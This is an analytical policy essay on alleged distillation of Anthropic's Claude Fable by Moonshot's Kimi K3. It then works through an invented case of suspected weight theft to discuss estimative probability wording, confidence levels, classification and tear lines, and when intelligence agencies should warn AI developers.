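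The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 15 July. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) compared it to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which switched between means of access to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had trained its models on servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, some of them in Thailand. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* points out that the post did not explain how the government knew, and *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that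 Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

Critics called the accusation "political" and "reckless" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Some argued that a model's outputs have no copyright, so copying them can't be theft of intellectual property. Even if that makes "stealing" the wrong word, Moonshot may still have distilled Fable.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, objected to the White House's account because Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. He joked that, by that account, Moonshot had trained a frontier model in 15 days. But Anthropic had first released Fable on 9 June, and it was offline again by that Friday night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Moonshot could therefore have started collecting Fable's answers five weeks before K3's launch, although Fable was available for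 less than three weeks of that time.

Xian's objection counts strongly against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but much less against the idea that it used them to finish K3. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, then spend less time teaching it to reason, write code and use tools. Answers collected from another model are most useful in the later stage. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, a rate that would yield more than nine million in a fortnight. Moonshot would still have had to train on the exchanges and test the result, but this would have been possible on a tight schedule if the rest of K3 was ready.

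K3's performance does little to settle whether it rests on stolen weights. On Artificial Analysis's index of nine tests, K3 scored 57, Anthropic's Fable 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Sol came closer to Fable than K3 did, and nobody takes that as a sign that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

K3's architecture is good evidence that it isn't a direct copy of an American model. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, which Moonshot released the year before, with one new component that also appears in another open model. Earlier in 2026, Moonshot had also published experiments on one of K3's unusual features, a way of connecting distant layers. If Kratsios is right about the GB300 servers, they are further evidence against a direct copy, because a company that had stolen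 a finished model would need them less for training. None of this is evidence against distillation, which works with any architecture and still requires a large training run.

K3 also sometimes says that it is Claude. A commenter on *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* put the rate at 40% of direct questions, compared with under 1% for the median model. In the experiment with Sonnet's answers, training on just 1,000 of them raised a large Qwen model's rate from 4.0% to 40.3%. K3's claims are therefore some evidence that Moonshot trained it on text written by Claude, but they provide very little evidence about how much text there was and none about whether Fable wrote it.

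The best public evidence that Moonshot distills Claude comes from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published months before K3, attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, aimed at skills such as coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but it can see the traffic, which outside critics can't. Its records are weaker evidence of what the distillation achieved. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Fox News that the gains were "substantial" but that the company could not measure them precisely (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). The exchanges also predate Fable.

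The public evidence therefore makes it likely that Moonshot distilled some version of Claude. It is plausible that Moonshot used Fable to train K3, but outsiders have little evidence of this beyond the government's claim. The government has since repeated that claim in its September advisory, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The advisory and Kratsios's post may rest on the same intelligence, so a reader who can't tell whether they do shouldn't count them as two separate confirmations.

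Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so Anthropic could compare them with Fable's. A match would be strong evidence of stolen weights, but the absence of one would neither support nor weaken the claim that K3 was distilled from Fable's answers. To support that claim, the government or Anthropic would need to show traffic to Fable during the weeks it was available, connect the accounts that sent it to Moonshot, and explain how they know that the answers were used to train K3.

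## Putting an uncertain theft into words: probability and confidence

The analysts in the invented case now estimate a 31% chance that the rival laboratory holds stolen weights, up from an initial 5%. They have to report this to other people, who may understand a phrase such as "unlikely" or "a serious possibility" quite differently from how the analysts meant it.

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay in a CIA journal, Sherman Kent described discovering this problem by accident. In March 1951, Kent and other senior analysts had warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds they meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and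 their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent proposed assigning probabilities to five phrases, from "almost certain" at about 93% down to "almost certainly not" at about 7%. Analysts would use "possible" only when they couldn't estimate the odds, and never with an adjective like "serious". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and pressed people individually instead.

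### The American and British scales

American and British agencies now have scales much like Kent's. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, gives theirs in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The British scale, called the probability yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

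| US phrase | US range | UK phrase | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
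| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its probability ranges. Defence Intelligence (2023), part of the UK's Ministry of Defence, says the gaps are there to avoid a false impression of accuracy. An analyst whose estimate falls in a gap, such as 37% or exactly 50%, has to pick a neighbouring phrase. The scale also includes "realistic possibility", the kind of expression Kent wanted to ban. A company told there is "a realistic possibility" of theft could easily miss that the analysts think it almost as likely as not.

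On both scales, 31% is "unlikely". The word is correct, since the analysts think there was probably no theft. But the estimate has risen sixfold, and a security chief who is told only "unlikely" may well be reassured. Kent noted in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, yet "unlikely" will probably sound more negative than the writer intends. He thought the writer could avoid this by adding a few words.

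An example with invented costs shows why the misunderstanding matters. Suppose a thorough search of the developer's logs costs $5 million and would find and close the thief's way in, while leaving it open would cost the company $100 million. The search is then worth paying for whenever the chance of theft is above 5%. The whole American range for "unlikely" is well above that, so the company would wrongly skip the search only if its managers took "unlikely" to mean "negligible".

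### How readers interpret the words

Official scales help only if readers know them. David Budescu and colleagues tested this with eight sentences from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has its own scale. One group of readers got a link to the scale, which they clicked about one time in eight. Another group saw the numerical range in brackets after each probability phrase. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that the ranges readers gave overlapped the official ones by an average of 18.5% with the link and 33.6% with the brackets.

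The climate scale is itself confusing because its categories overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66%, which includes the range for "very likely". Wintle and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with Directive 203. They showed eight sentences from American intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability the writers could have meant. They scored each answer by dividing its overlap with the official range by the total span of the two ranges. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20%, so someone who took it to mean 1 to 15% would share 10 points out of 19 and score 53%.

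Readers who saw only the words scored 32% on average. A link to the scale raised the average to 39%, but more than half of the readers who had the link never opened it. A pop-up that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase raised the average to 40%, and putting the range in brackets raised it to 66%.

"Unlikely" fared worst of the four phrases tested because readers' estimates varied so widely. The average best estimate for it was 29% in the sentences, which is close to what the invented agency would mean, and 22% when people saw the phrase alone. But best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely", so many readers were far from the average. An agency writing to one company can't assume that its reader will be close to the average. The participants were members of the public, not security executives, but an executive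 who has never worked in government has no particular reason to know Directive 203 either.

Negative phrases may also draw readers' attention to reasons why something won't happen. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though other people had assigned the two phrases the same numbers.

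A more hopeful phrase can mislead in the other direction, so that almost the same probability that could persuade a company to ignore a theft could instead encourage a leader to act. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the American military chiefs privately thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

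If a report gives a probability as both a word and a number, putting the number first seems to work best. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a European food-safety document, describes an experiment comparing "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to think of outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, but when the number came first, their answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one.

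### Confidence is a separate judgment

Analysts also rate their confidence in an estimate as low, moderate or high. The probability is how likely they think the claim is, and the confidence level is how good a basis they think they have for that estimate. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a fair coin, where most people would put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. British analysts base this confidence rating on their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

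Readers easily confuse probability with confidence, which is why ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Intelligence agencies have also confused them. In January 2017 they published an assessment that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the American election. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. The report included a glossary of likelihood phrases, but none of them appeared in the main judgments. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less likely or only the evidence thinner. "Low confidence", as in some published assessments of COVID-19's origin, is even easier to misread, because it sounds like "probably false".

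Confidence in the invented 31% should be low. The estimate depends on one junior employee who hasn't seen the files, and on a starting probability that nobody can check. Reasonable changes to the assumptions gave 19% in one calculation and 49% in another, a range from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance" on the American scale.

Low confidence means that new evidence could easily move the 31% estimate in either direction, not that the theft is less likely than 31%. If the developer has to decide tonight whether to change its passwords, it should give a 31% chance the same weight whether the analysts' confidence is low or high. Confidence matters more when the developer can wait. A good fingerprint test would move the estimate a long way, so it makes sense to run one before doing anything drastic, such as suspending staff.

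### The same judgment written three ways

The agency could send the developer the word alone:

> It is unlikely that the laboratory holds a copy of your model's weights.

A reader who knows the American scale will understand that the chance of a theft is between 20% and 45%, but anyone else will gather only that the agency doesn't think there was one, and may not see why it wrote to them.

Adding a number takes only a few more words:

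> There is about a 30% chance (unlikely) that the laboratory holds a copy of your model's weights.

The developer can now compare the risk with the cost of a search. But it still doesn't know whether the estimate comes from years of surveillance or a single remark, so it can't judge whether waiting a week might settle the matter.

A fuller version would give the confidence level and the reason for it:

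> There is about a 30% chance that the laboratory holds a copy of your model's weights. Our earlier estimate was about 5%. We have low confidence in the new figure because it depends heavily on one uncorroborated report and on an assumption about how common such thefts are. Other reasonable assumptions would give figures between about 20% and 50%.

The developer learns from this that something has changed, by how much, and how tentative the estimate is. It can also see that one good piece of evidence might change the estimate considerably. To protect its source, the agency might have to cut the mention of a single report, but it could keep the numbers and the confidence level.

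### Are the numbers accurate enough to use?

The usual objection to numerical probabilities is false precision. The UK government says its analysts use words because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look more exact than it is. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond the analyst's gut feeling.

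Friedman and colleagues tested whether such fine distinctions carry any information. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made about world politics and rounded each to the middle of a wider range, as if the forecaster had used a phrase instead of a number. They compared the errors before and after rounding using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 31% scores 0.48 if the event happens and 0.10 if it doesn't. The table shows how much rounding increased the average error. "Superforecasters" were the most accurate 2% of volunteers each year.

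| | Seven phrases of Directive 203 | Three confidence levels | Two categories, such as "we assess" or its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were already small. Even so, an agency that writes "we assess with moderate confidence" without giving a probability loses much of what its best analysts know. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a real concern, but that using vague categories discards the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters".

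Rounding to the seven official phrases did much less damage. In the invented case it would do almost none, because the middle of the American range for "unlikely" is 32.5%. But that assumes the reader knows the range and takes its midpoint, which most readers in Wintle's experiment didn't do. For a warning to a company, the best argument for a number is that the reader will understand it. The agency can easily avoid false precision by writing "about 30%" instead of "31%", or by giving a range.

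A more serious worry is that the analysts' numbers may be wrong, however clearly they write them. The evidence is mixed. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, which the unit left out of its finished reports, and outside experts later judged what had happened. 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. The analysts were, if anything, too cautious, since raising their 75% forecasts to 90% and lowering their 25% forecasts to 10% improved the match with events. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same caution in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words.

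Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries, asking most of them about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

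If the invented agency's analysts resemble the Canadians, the true chance of theft is probably below 31%. If they resemble Friedman's officials, they may have been too quick to settle on one explanation, and their low estimates should be raised. The Canadian results are probably the better guide to a finished assessment, because the Canadian analysts were specialists whose managers reviewed their work, whereas Friedman's officials were answering a survey quickly. But Mandel and Barnes left out judgments about the causes of past events, which are closer to the question of whether someone has already stolen a model. An agency could learn more about its own analysts by recording their probabilities in ordinary hacking cases and checking them against what investigators later establish. Even brief feedback seems to help. Officials who spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence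 had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't.

Policymakers can also misuse a number by repeating it without the caveats. Kent's office once had to produce tables about a foreign country's future nuclear weapons with almost no evidence. The staff feared that someone would separate the tables from the warnings, so they printed an instruction across the tables in red not to use them without the cautionary text. A minister who wanted to blame a rival state could turn "about 30%" into "one chance in three that they stole it", and one who wanted to do nothing could say that the agency was 70% sure nothing had happened. Both statements are arithmetically close to what the analysts believe, but phrases such as "unlikely" and "a fair chance" leave more room for a careless or motivated reader to distort the estimate, and make it harder to prove afterwards that the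 reader got it wrong.

Some practitioners think the official scales are too cumbersome to use. One, writing in The Cipher Brief, argues that the best intelligence work is often a quick email or phone call, and recalls unproductive debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely". This complaint is fair for phrases but much less so for numbers, since "about 30%" is quick to say on the phone. The same writer uses a number to clarify the prediction that analysts are "quite unlikely" to consult Directive 203, explaining in brackets that this means less than 30% of the time.

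### What else a warning should contain

ODNI requires analysts to discuss other plausible explanations, identify evidence that would change their judgment, and consider how old their information is. Britain's office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025) sets similar standards. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) caution in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that such rules are based more on the opinions of respected insiders than on scientific tests.

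There is good experimental evidence for discussing alternatives. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. People tended to overestimate the chance of whichever claim they were asked about. Friedman thinks a similar bias may have contributed to the mistake in 2002 over Iraq's aluminium tubes, which were for rockets, when American analysts concentrated on whether they were for enriching uranium.

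An analyst who considers only whether the weights were stolen may make the same mistake. The mistake is harder to make if the analyst divides 100% among the three explanations. In the invented case, the warning would give probabilities of about 60% for distillation, about 30% for theft and just under 10% for independent work. The developer can use all three figures, because distillation and theft call for different searches.

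The warning should also list the evidence that would change the estimate, especially evidence the developer could supply, such as the result of a fingerprint test or logs showing that an employee's account copied terabytes of files for no known reason. PHIA asks analysts to identify opportunities to collect more information where appropriate, and here the best one may be to ask the developer.

The agency should give the likely period of the theft as well as the age of the report, or say plainly that it doesn't know. A source may report in June a conversation overheard in March about a copy made the previous autumn. If the agency dates its warning November and gives no other date, the company's security team will probably start with the most recent logs and find nothing. If the company has already deleted its logs from the period of the theft, it should look for older backups before it spends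 weeks searching the wrong period.

Finally, ODNI and PHIA both want analysts to explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. For the developer, the rise from 5% to about 30% is a reason to act now. If the source later says that the "model files" were only a few gigabytes, the estimate will fall, and the agency should report that as promptly as it reported the rise. At least one person, and preferably several, should check each warning against all of these standards before it goes out. In *Better Together*, fifteen people scored 64 practice reports against criteria drawn from Directive 203. Individual scores were unreliable even after training, and the paper recommends at least three reviewers.

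## How classified reporting is made fit to share

A warning that met all these standards could still be illegal to send because the report behind it is classified. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), better known as Executive Order 13526, requires a reader to have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Few people at an AI company meet these conditions, so the agency usually has to write a version that others may read.

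The order is still in force, and ODNI's directives explain how to apply it to intelligence. *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list from the Federation of American Scientists, shows changes to other directives as late as March 2025 but none to those described here.

### Who can pass a report on

Suppose the CIA runs the source in the invented case, and the FBI wants to warn the developer. An agency that receives a classified report can normally pass it to other American organisations whose staff meet the conditions for access. But if the CIA marks the report ORCON ("originator controlled"), the FBI needs the CIA's permission to share it.

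ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* allows this marking when, for example, a report would reveal a source that a rival could neutralise, or when disclosing the report could prompt a foreign government to hunt for spies. The invented report meets both tests. Readers also need permission before they take investigative, operational or legal action on a report with this marking. Even a cleared executive who had read the invented report probably couldn't order a search of the company's logs because of it without permission.

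The FBI's request has to list every proposed recipient and use. The CIA should review it within three days and generally decide within seven, or within 24 hours if the matter is urgent. If the CIA refuses, it must give written reasons, and the FBI can ultimately appeal to the Director of National Intelligence.

Agencies share a classified report with allies by naming who may receive it. Under ODNI's *ICPG 710.2/403.5*, if the CIA marks a report "REL TO" Britain, nobody may release it in any form to a foreign recipient the marking doesn't name without the CIA's consent. A British agency would therefore probably need American permission before it warned a British developer. Likewise, if the report came from an ally's source, an American agency would probably need that ally's permission before it warned an American developer.

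### What a reader could work out

Before the CIA agrees to share anything, its reviewers have to consider what the rival's security service could infer if it obtained the warning. Removing the source's name is easy, but the reviewers also have to estimate how many people could have known each remaining detail.

Suppose 60 people at the laboratory know about the stolen files. Of these, 20 know that the copy arrived in the autumn, and 15 were at work on the day the source overheard the conversation. A warning that mentioned one of these details would leave 20 or 15 possible sources, but a warning that mentioned both would leave about five if the groups overlap only by chance. Executive Order 13526 addresses this problem by letting officials classify a combination of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts don't.

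An indicator of compromise usually passes this review easily. If thieves connected to the developer from an internet address, that address may be in the developer's logs, a cloud provider's records and a security vendor's files, so a rival that saw it in a warning couldn't easily tell who had noticed it. The developer could also search for the address without knowing how the agency learned of it. The exception is an address the thieves haven't used yet, because the agency could probably have learned it only by spying on them.

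It is much harder to disguise how the agency knows that a rival laboratory has the weights. If the laboratory uses its copy only in private, the agency can learn of it only from the laboratory's staff or computers. However vaguely the agency words the claim, the laboratory will suspect an informer or a network breach. The agency can plausibly attribute the claim to another source only if there is also evidence that outsiders could have found.

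### Rewriting the invented report

A tear line is the part of an intelligence report that gives its substance without the sensitive details, so that more people can read it. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires one on most threat reports marked ORCON. The facts and judgments in it must be consistent with the original, but an agency may leave out counterintelligence information, material from sensitive foreign partners, and anything that identifies the source. Those exceptions could cover most of what a spy inside a laboratory reports.

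An agency can also downgrade the information itself, or lower its classification. Under Executive Order 13526, this normally takes an authorised official of the agency that produced the information, or the Director of National Intelligence after consulting that agency's head. The FBI, for example, can't downgrade a CIA report to warn a developer. A tear line is usually easier to request, because the original report keeps its classification.

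With some details added, the invented report might read like this:

> A junior employee of the laboratory told us on 3 June that two colleagues on the training team said in March that they were working from the American company's model files, which had arrived the previous autumn. The employee has not seen the files. Our tests show that the laboratory's newest model shares rare mistakes with the company's model and declines some requests in almost the same words. We estimate a 30% chance that the laboratory holds stolen weights and a 60% chance that it distilled the model. We have low confidence in these estimates.

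If outsiders can also use the laboratory's model, an unclassified tear line might read:

> A foreign laboratory's newest model makes some of the same rare mistakes as yours and declines some requests in almost the same words. Based on all our information, we estimate a 30% chance that the laboratory holds stolen weights and a 60% chance that it distilled your model. We have low confidence in these estimates. Any theft probably happened after January of last year.

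The tear line keeps the judgment, but the developer loses a good deal of help:

| Detail removed | Why the agency removed it | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| The overheard remark | Few people could have heard it | The chance to ask whether "model files" meant weights or saved answers |
| The autumn date | Only some of the staff know it | A three-month search, which becomes one of about 18 months |
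| The laboratory's name | It would show whom the agency is watching | The chance to run its own fingerprint tests on the right model |

Even the 30% estimate could reveal that the agency has secret evidence, and roughly how strong it is. In the earlier calculation, the similarities alone raised the probability of theft to only about 10%, and the source's report raised it to 30%. A reader who made the same calculation could see that the similarities don't account for the full 30%. The agency can't write 10% instead, because the tear line must be consistent with the original. It could omit the estimate, but then the developer would learn only of a resemblance and would probably attribute it to distillation.

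This rewriting works only because the agency can mention a resemblance. If the laboratory had kept its model private, the agency could have said little more than that theft was possible. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that when intelligence is too sensitive to share, agencies can still share what they know about securing facilities. Such advice might help the developer protect its next model, but it would give it no reason to search for a theft that had already happened.

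Executive Order 13526 also lets an agency head show classified information to people without clearances in an emergency, if lives are in immediate danger or the country's defence requires it. An agency might argue that this exception applies while a rival is copying a frontier model's weights, but that argument would be much harder to make months after the copying ended.

### The duty to warn about threats to life

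Intelligence Community Directive 191, which ODNI issued in July 2015, requires American intelligence agencies to warn people whom someone plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap. The duty applies when an agency has "credible and specific information" about an impending threat, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). The intended victim does not have to be American, and the target can be a place of business, but the danger must be to people.

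The agency that holds the information decides whether the duty to warn applies. It can waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger its staff, sources, methods or operations, or if the victim already knows of the threat. It can also deliver the warning anonymously. Rick Francona, a former intelligence officer, recalled going with a CIA team in northern Iraq in 1995 to tell an American missionary that Iran's Revolutionary Guards planned to kill him. The team said they were from the State Department.

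ODNI has not published a reason for leaving out theft. The reason is probably that murder plots are rare and a death can't be undone, whereas foreign spies routinely steal commercial secrets. A duty covering every such theft would require agencies to risk exposing sources over losses that most companies survive.

ODNI's Directive 190 does treat threats to economic and computer security as urgent. The "critical information" it covers requires the immediate attention of the President and the National Security Council, and includes foreign actions that could imminently and materially jeopardise vital American economic or cyberspace interests (Federation of American Scientists, 2015). The theft of a frontier model could therefore be serious enough for an agency to alert the President, yet the agency would have no duty under Directive 191 to tell the company.

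President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), didn't change this. It ordered agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure their AI. These partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, so an agency can comply without ever telling a developer about a particular theft.

### Whether the duty should cover stolen weights

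The main argument for a similar duty is that an agency risks losing a source when it warns a developer, while the developer gets the benefit. In the earlier example, a search of the logs cost $5 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if there had been a theft. At a 30% chance of theft, a warning that prompted the search would be worth $25 million to the developer. If the warning also had a 10% chance of exposing the source, at a cost to the agency equivalent to $150 million, its expected cost would be $15 million. The warning would therefore be worth sending, but the agency would bear all of that cost and receive none of the benefit.

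The conclusion depends on the value of the source. If the source were worth $300 million, the expected cost would be $30 million and silence would be the better choice. A source inside a rival's laboratory may be worth that much, since the same person might report the next theft. No sum can represent the risk to that person's life. Agencies have good reason to worry about careless disclosure. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a former official who warned that it could ruin tools for hacking foreign systems, damage relationships with foreign partners and get people killed.

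An agency's caution is harder to trust when nobody outside can check it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"* describes a lawsuit seeking records on whether agencies had warned the journalist Jamal Khashoggi before his murder. Four agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, refused to confirm or deny that they had such records. Congress has since passed a law, the U.S. Code's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials*, that requires agencies to notify the FBI when they warn an American inside the United States and requires the FBI to keep a record of those warnings. The record does not cover decisions not to warn.

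Even if the duty were extended, the invented report wouldn't meet Directive 191's standard, since it is neither specific nor about an impending event, and one uncorroborated remark may not make it credible. A lower standard would produce more false alarms. A duty that protects AI companies but not the makers of jet engines or medicines is also hard to justify. One possible answer is that a stolen frontier model, unlike a stolen drug formula, could help a rival state attack other targets, but Congress would have to decide which models were dangerous enough to qualify.

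A reliable duty to warn could also help a rival find the source. The rival's security service could tell one suspected employee that the laboratory had stolen a model from one American company, and name a different company to another employee. If one of those companies suddenly replaced its passwords and began searching its logs, the security service would know which employee was the source. This trick can work without a duty to warn, but it works better when the agency has to pass the story on.

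Agencies could avoid that trap by waiving the duty whenever their evidence came from a person inside the laboratory. But evidence that a rival possesses stolen weights will often come from such people, so the waiver could cover most of the cases that matter. A duty to decide whether to warn, and to record that decision, would therefore be easier to defend than a duty to disclose. It would put no source at risk, and an inspector with the right clearance could later check whether the agency had good reasons for withholding warnings.

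Agencies also need a reason to share more. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually classify too much, and awards for staff who successfully challenge a classification. The proposal is about public access to government records, but agencies could apply the idea to warnings, for instance by crediting officers in performance reviews for tear lines that helped a company find an intruder.

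### Time limits

Declassification under the time limits in Executive Order 13526 comes too late to help a developer. If officials can't choose an earlier date, they normally mark information for declassification after ten years, or up to 25 if it is more sensitive. Information that would identify a human source can stay secret for longer. A developer that keeps its logs for the usual 90 days would have deleted them by then.

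The deadlines for tear lines are much shorter. Agencies generally have seven days to answer a routine request, and 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or US critical infrastructure. But these deadlines apply only once someone requests a tear line, and a developer can't request one about a theft it hasn't heard of. The agency can also meet the deadline by refusing. The requester may then appeal to the agency's head, but ODNI's directive sets no deadline for the appeal.

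In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center and argues that "time-driven downgrading" will be essential for sharing intelligence with AI companies. This presumably means that a report's classification would fall after a set period unless officials acted to keep it, though Hersman doesn't suggest how long.

Automatic downgrading would suit indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of attackers' servers. Attackers change servers quickly, so after a month or two there may be little left to protect, and a developer could still search its stored logs for an old address. Automatic downgrading would be dangerous for reports from human sources. A junior employee who informs for the agency will be in as much danger in September as in June, and a fixed release date could force the agency to choose between leaving the source exposed and ending the source's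 work.

For human sources, setting a deadline for the decision would be safer. Once analysts put the chance of theft above, say, 20%, the agency could have seven days either to send the developer a tear line or to have a senior official sign a 30-day waiver. At each renewal, the official would have to check whether the source had left the laboratory or the agency had found other evidence it could safely mention. In the meantime, the agency could ask the developer to keep its logs longer. It could make the same request of every frontier developer to avoid drawing attention to one company.

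## What to tell a developer when theft is suspected but unproved

Neither the agency nor the developer can get stolen weights back, so a warning is useful only for what it lets the developer do next, such as closing the route the thief used before they return. The developer can take most of these steps knowing much less than the agency does.

| What the developer can still do | The least it needs to know |
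|---|---|
| Keep logs and backups it would otherwise delete | How far back the theft might go |
| Close the way in | What kind of account or system the thief probably used |
| Search the logs | The same, and a likely period |
| Protect the next model better | That someone may have taken weights, not just outputs |
| Change its release plans | Which model the rival may have, and how likely that is |
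| Test the rival's model | Which laboratory made it |

Only the test requires the laboratory's name, and none of the steps requires the developer to know that the agency has a source there.

Developers already have public reasons to protect their next models better. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third level of RAND's five-level security scale. Companies at that level can cope with routine attacks, but Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that even the third level falls well short of what a company needs against a state like China. Better security is expensive, and a company may put it off while the danger seems remote, but a 30% chance that a thief has already taken one model is a good reason to pay for it before training the next.

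A suspected theft may give a developer reason to widen access to a model sooner. The developer might be withholding the model because it is too good at finding flaws in software. If a rival has the weights, withholding the model no longer keeps it from the rival, but does keep it from people who could repair those flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model first to 12 American companies so that they could patch their software before attackers found the flaws. A developer that suspected a theft might extend such a programme sooner, but would need a reasonably high probability of theft to justify this, because every new user is another possible route for misuse.

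### A rule for deciding whether to warn

An agency can compare what a warning would save with what it would cost. Let *p* be the probability of theft, *L* the loss a warning would avert if there had been one, *C* the developer's cost of responding, and *S* the expected cost to the source. The agency should warn if

*p* × *L* > *C* + *S*,

or, equivalently, if *p* is above (*C* + *S*) / *L*.

*L* covers only what the developer can still save, so it leaves out the value of the stolen model, which no warning can recover. Suppose the theft of its next model would cost the company $500 million, an undisturbed thief has a 50% chance of stealing it, and a warning would prevent 40% of such thefts. *L* is then $500 million × 0.5 × 0.4, or $100 million.

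Suppose also that *C* is $20 million. The log search in the earlier example cost $5 million, but here the developer also replaces its passwords and keys and moves its next model to better-guarded servers. A full warning would name the laboratory, give the date and explain what the source heard. If sending it has a 10% chance of exposing a source worth $150 million, *S* is $15 million. The threshold is then (20 + 15) / 100, or 35%. The analysts' estimate of 31% is below the threshold, so the agency should not send the full warning.

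The agency could write something narrower. Suppose it knows from other cases that this state's hackers often use contractors' accounts:

> There is about a 30% chance that someone has copied your model's weights. If so, they probably used a contractor's account after January of last year. Please replace contractors' passwords and keys, and search those accounts first.

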